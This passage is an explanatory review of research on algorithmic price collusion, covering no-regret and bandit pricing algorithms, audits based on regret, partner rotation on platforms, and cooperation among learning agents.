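A seller using a no-regret algorithm can still help keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study a market in which customers will pay up to 1, production costs nothing and the cheaper seller serves everyone. The competitive price is close to 0. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimiser, draws its price from the same distribution every round, whatever happens.

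Suppose the optimiser picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = ½. A no-regret learner must therefore end up charging about ½ almost all the time. On average, it earns ¼ a round, the optimiser earns ⅛, and customers pay ⅜.

The optimiser can do better by drawing its price at random, so that the price exceeds p with probability 1/(ep) for p between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1. The learner then earns the same amount on average, p × 1/(ep) = 1/e, at every price p in that range. Slightly raising the probability of prices near the top of the range makes almost 1 the learner's most profitable price. The optimiser then usually has the lower price and also earns about 1/e. Customers pay about 0.74 on average, which matches the numerical results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues.

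The optimiser cannot be threatening its rival, because it never responds to what the rival does. If the learner's algorithm also has no swap regret, neither seller could gain more than negligibly by switching to any other algorithm. Punishment does not enforce the high prices here, and they do not result from a failure to explore, so satisficing does not explain them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a narrower view, that some high prices reflect one seller's failure to compete rather than collusion between several.

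The optimiser would fail the audit because its regret is large. The learner charges almost 1, so the optimiser could have earned almost 1 in every round by charging slightly less, instead of 0.37. Prices become competitive if both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms, so a regulator has to test every seller in the market, including those with very simple programs.

Ordinary regret is a less reliable standard. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive in their market if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms. This common family of algorithms rarely chooses a price that would clearly have done worse on average so far. But in a market with less perfect competition, Hartline and colleagues constructed a rival that manipulates such an algorithm into charging high prices for a substantial share of the time. Both sellers profit, and their ordinary regret still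 approaches zero.

### Simpler sellers that ignore their rivals

If sophisticated learners cause trouble, a regulator might prefer sellers whose programs do not look at rivals at all. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, tested programs of this kind. Each treats prices as the arms of a slot machine, a type of problem called a multi-armed bandit, and chooses the price with the highest index:

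index = average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. The second term favours prices the seller has rarely tried.

Two such sellers can become synchronised by accident. Suppose that in the two-price market, one opens with the high price and earns 0, while the other opens with the low price and earns 5. Each then tries the other price, and their profits are reversed. Both have now recorded 0 for the high price and 5 for the low one, so without random noise in profits, they make identical choices from then on. Neither undercuts the other again, so the average profit each has recorded for the low price falls towards 1 and the average for the high price rises towards 3.

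In the main simulations, sellers chose from 91 prices for 2 million rounds. The competitive price was 0.40 and the joint-profit price was 0.80. Long-run prices were statistically indistinguishable from the competitive price when random noise in profits was large, and from the joint-profit price when it was small. As the noise decreased, the share of runs in which the two sellers' prices ended within a cent of each other rose from 3 to 69 per cent.

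Prices were competitive at every noise level when sellers broke the synchrony by picking a random price in 1 per cent of rounds and the price with the best average in the rest. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) generalises both findings. Identical bandit algorithms with no randomness always end in high prices, while a broad class of randomised ones never does so in the long run. However, a little randomness, for instance only in how the algorithm breaks ties, may not be enough.

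Sellers that fit a demand curve without including rivals' prices, like those Baek and colleagues studied, face a related problem. Once their prices move together, each seller underestimates how many customers it would win by cutting only its own price.

Sellers that first explore lower prices can end up charging higher ones. In the earlier example with a competitive price of 3.33 and a joint-profit price of 5, two sellers that both explore narrowly around 4 stay near 4. If both explore around 2, below the competitive price, they eventually reach 5. Baek and colleagues prove this for sellers with the same average exploration price, in the limit of very little variation and very many rounds. High prices also appeared in their simulations of the Boston rental market, which had varied products and customers and a limited number of rounds.

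*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) compares sellers that ignore rivals' prices with sellers that take them into account. If all sellers ignore rivals' prices and experiment less over time, chance determines where prices settle. Of three simulated runs with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the price that maximizes joint profit, and one in between.

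This situation may not last, because a seller that experiments much more than the others learns demand well while the others keep losing revenue, so each has a reason to experiment more. Once all sellers experiment persistently, prices become competitive, but the experiments cost every seller some revenue. A seller that includes rivals' prices in its model avoids that cost. Wu and Zeevi find that such a seller earns the competitive profit whether or not its rival does the same, while a seller that ignores rivals earns less.

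On this account, self-interest leads sellers to a better model of demand and to competitive prices. The argument holds only if sellers that ignore each other are drawn into the race to experiment. Two sellers that stopped exploring at a high price would earn more than two well-informed competitors, and the results of Baek and colleagues show that sellers can stop there without planning to. The well-informed sellers also maximise only current revenue. More patient sellers that knew the demand curve could more easily calculate the cost of a price war.

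### Changing the partner or the marketplace

A platform that decides which agents trade with each other can change their partners without changing their programs. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested this in a randomised experiment with a version of the standard market. Four agents set prices by Q-learning. In some runs each agent kept the same partner throughout, and in others the platform randomly re-paired the agents after every episode, which lasted 50 rounds on average.

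Keeping the same partner raised the profit index by an average of 0.27 over training, and the difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. In half of the runs, sellers could not see their rivals' prices, so they could not punish an undercut. Keeping the same partner still raised prices in those runs, and the difference in the profit index was 0.52 at the end of training. When sellers could see each other's prices, the difference had shrunk by the end of training and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

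Rotation therefore seems to work best against coordination that involves no punishment. Arslan and colleagues suspect spontaneous coupling, which requires two learners to go through the same sequence of prices. However, only about half of the predictions they made to test this explanation held. In another experiment with simpler Q-learners, agents that each had about three permanent partners earned little more than agents with changing partners. So the number of partners may matter more than how often they change, although the estimate is imprecise.

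Rotation also has practical limits. Two neighbouring petrol stations will always compete with each other. The retrained sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study also recovered most of their profits after a single change of partner.

A platform can also change how much sellers gain from cutting prices. Asker and colleagues report that Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest found marketplace designs that limit collusion even among Q-learning merchants, and that can benefit both consumers and the platform. One such design directs more buyers to sellers that cut their prices.

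In the two-price market, sellers who answer any undercut with low prices for ever can sustain the high price at discount factors of ½ or more. A one-time bonus of 1 for undercutting raises this threshold to 0.6. If the platform instead sends all buyers, throughout the price war, to the seller who undercut first, that seller earns 2 a round instead of 1, and the threshold rises to ⅔. Very patient sellers could still sustain the high price against either reward. Milder punishments are easier to overcome with a bonus. Where undercutting pays 4, win-stay, lose-shift can be an equilibrium, but a bonus of 1 makes undercutting profitable at any discount factor below 1, so it no longer is.

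Satisficers need a different rule, because sellers that are satisfied with a profit of 3 never undercut, so they never discover the bonus. A platform could make them try other prices by showing their products to fewer buyers when both prices are high. But if this only reduced their profit from 3 to 1.5, their aspirations could fall to between 1 and 1.5, and joint high prices would lock in again. The platform would have to reduce the profit from joint high prices to below 1, which is what sellers earn when both prices are low.

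### When cooperation is the goal

Two robots that share a corridor might face the same payoffs as the two sellers, with giving way equivalent to charging the high price. With short-sighted counterfactual updating or no-regret learning, both would learn to push ahead, and each would earn 1 instead of 3. In Crandall and Goodrich's simulated population, the regret-minimising rule died out.

The conflict arises only when exploiting a cooperative partner earns more than cooperating. If pushing ahead earned 2 instead of 5, robots using counterfactual updating would find nothing better than the 3 they get from mutual cooperation, so they would keep cooperating. A designer can therefore use counterfactual updating safely in pure coordination problems, such as agreeing on which side to pass.

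Rotating partners could weaken cooperation within a lasting pair while preparing agents to work with strangers. Arslan and colleagues note that methods for steering a partner's learning towards cooperation rely on the partner staying. But agents that train with one fixed partner often fail with a new one, so developers train them with a varied pool.

Agents that update on counterfactual payoffs can lose the entire gain from cooperation. In Stimpson and Goodrich's contribution game, pairs of satisficing agents usually came close to the best joint payoff of 1, but short-sighted agents that correctly calculated counterfactual payoffs would all contribute nothing and earn 0.
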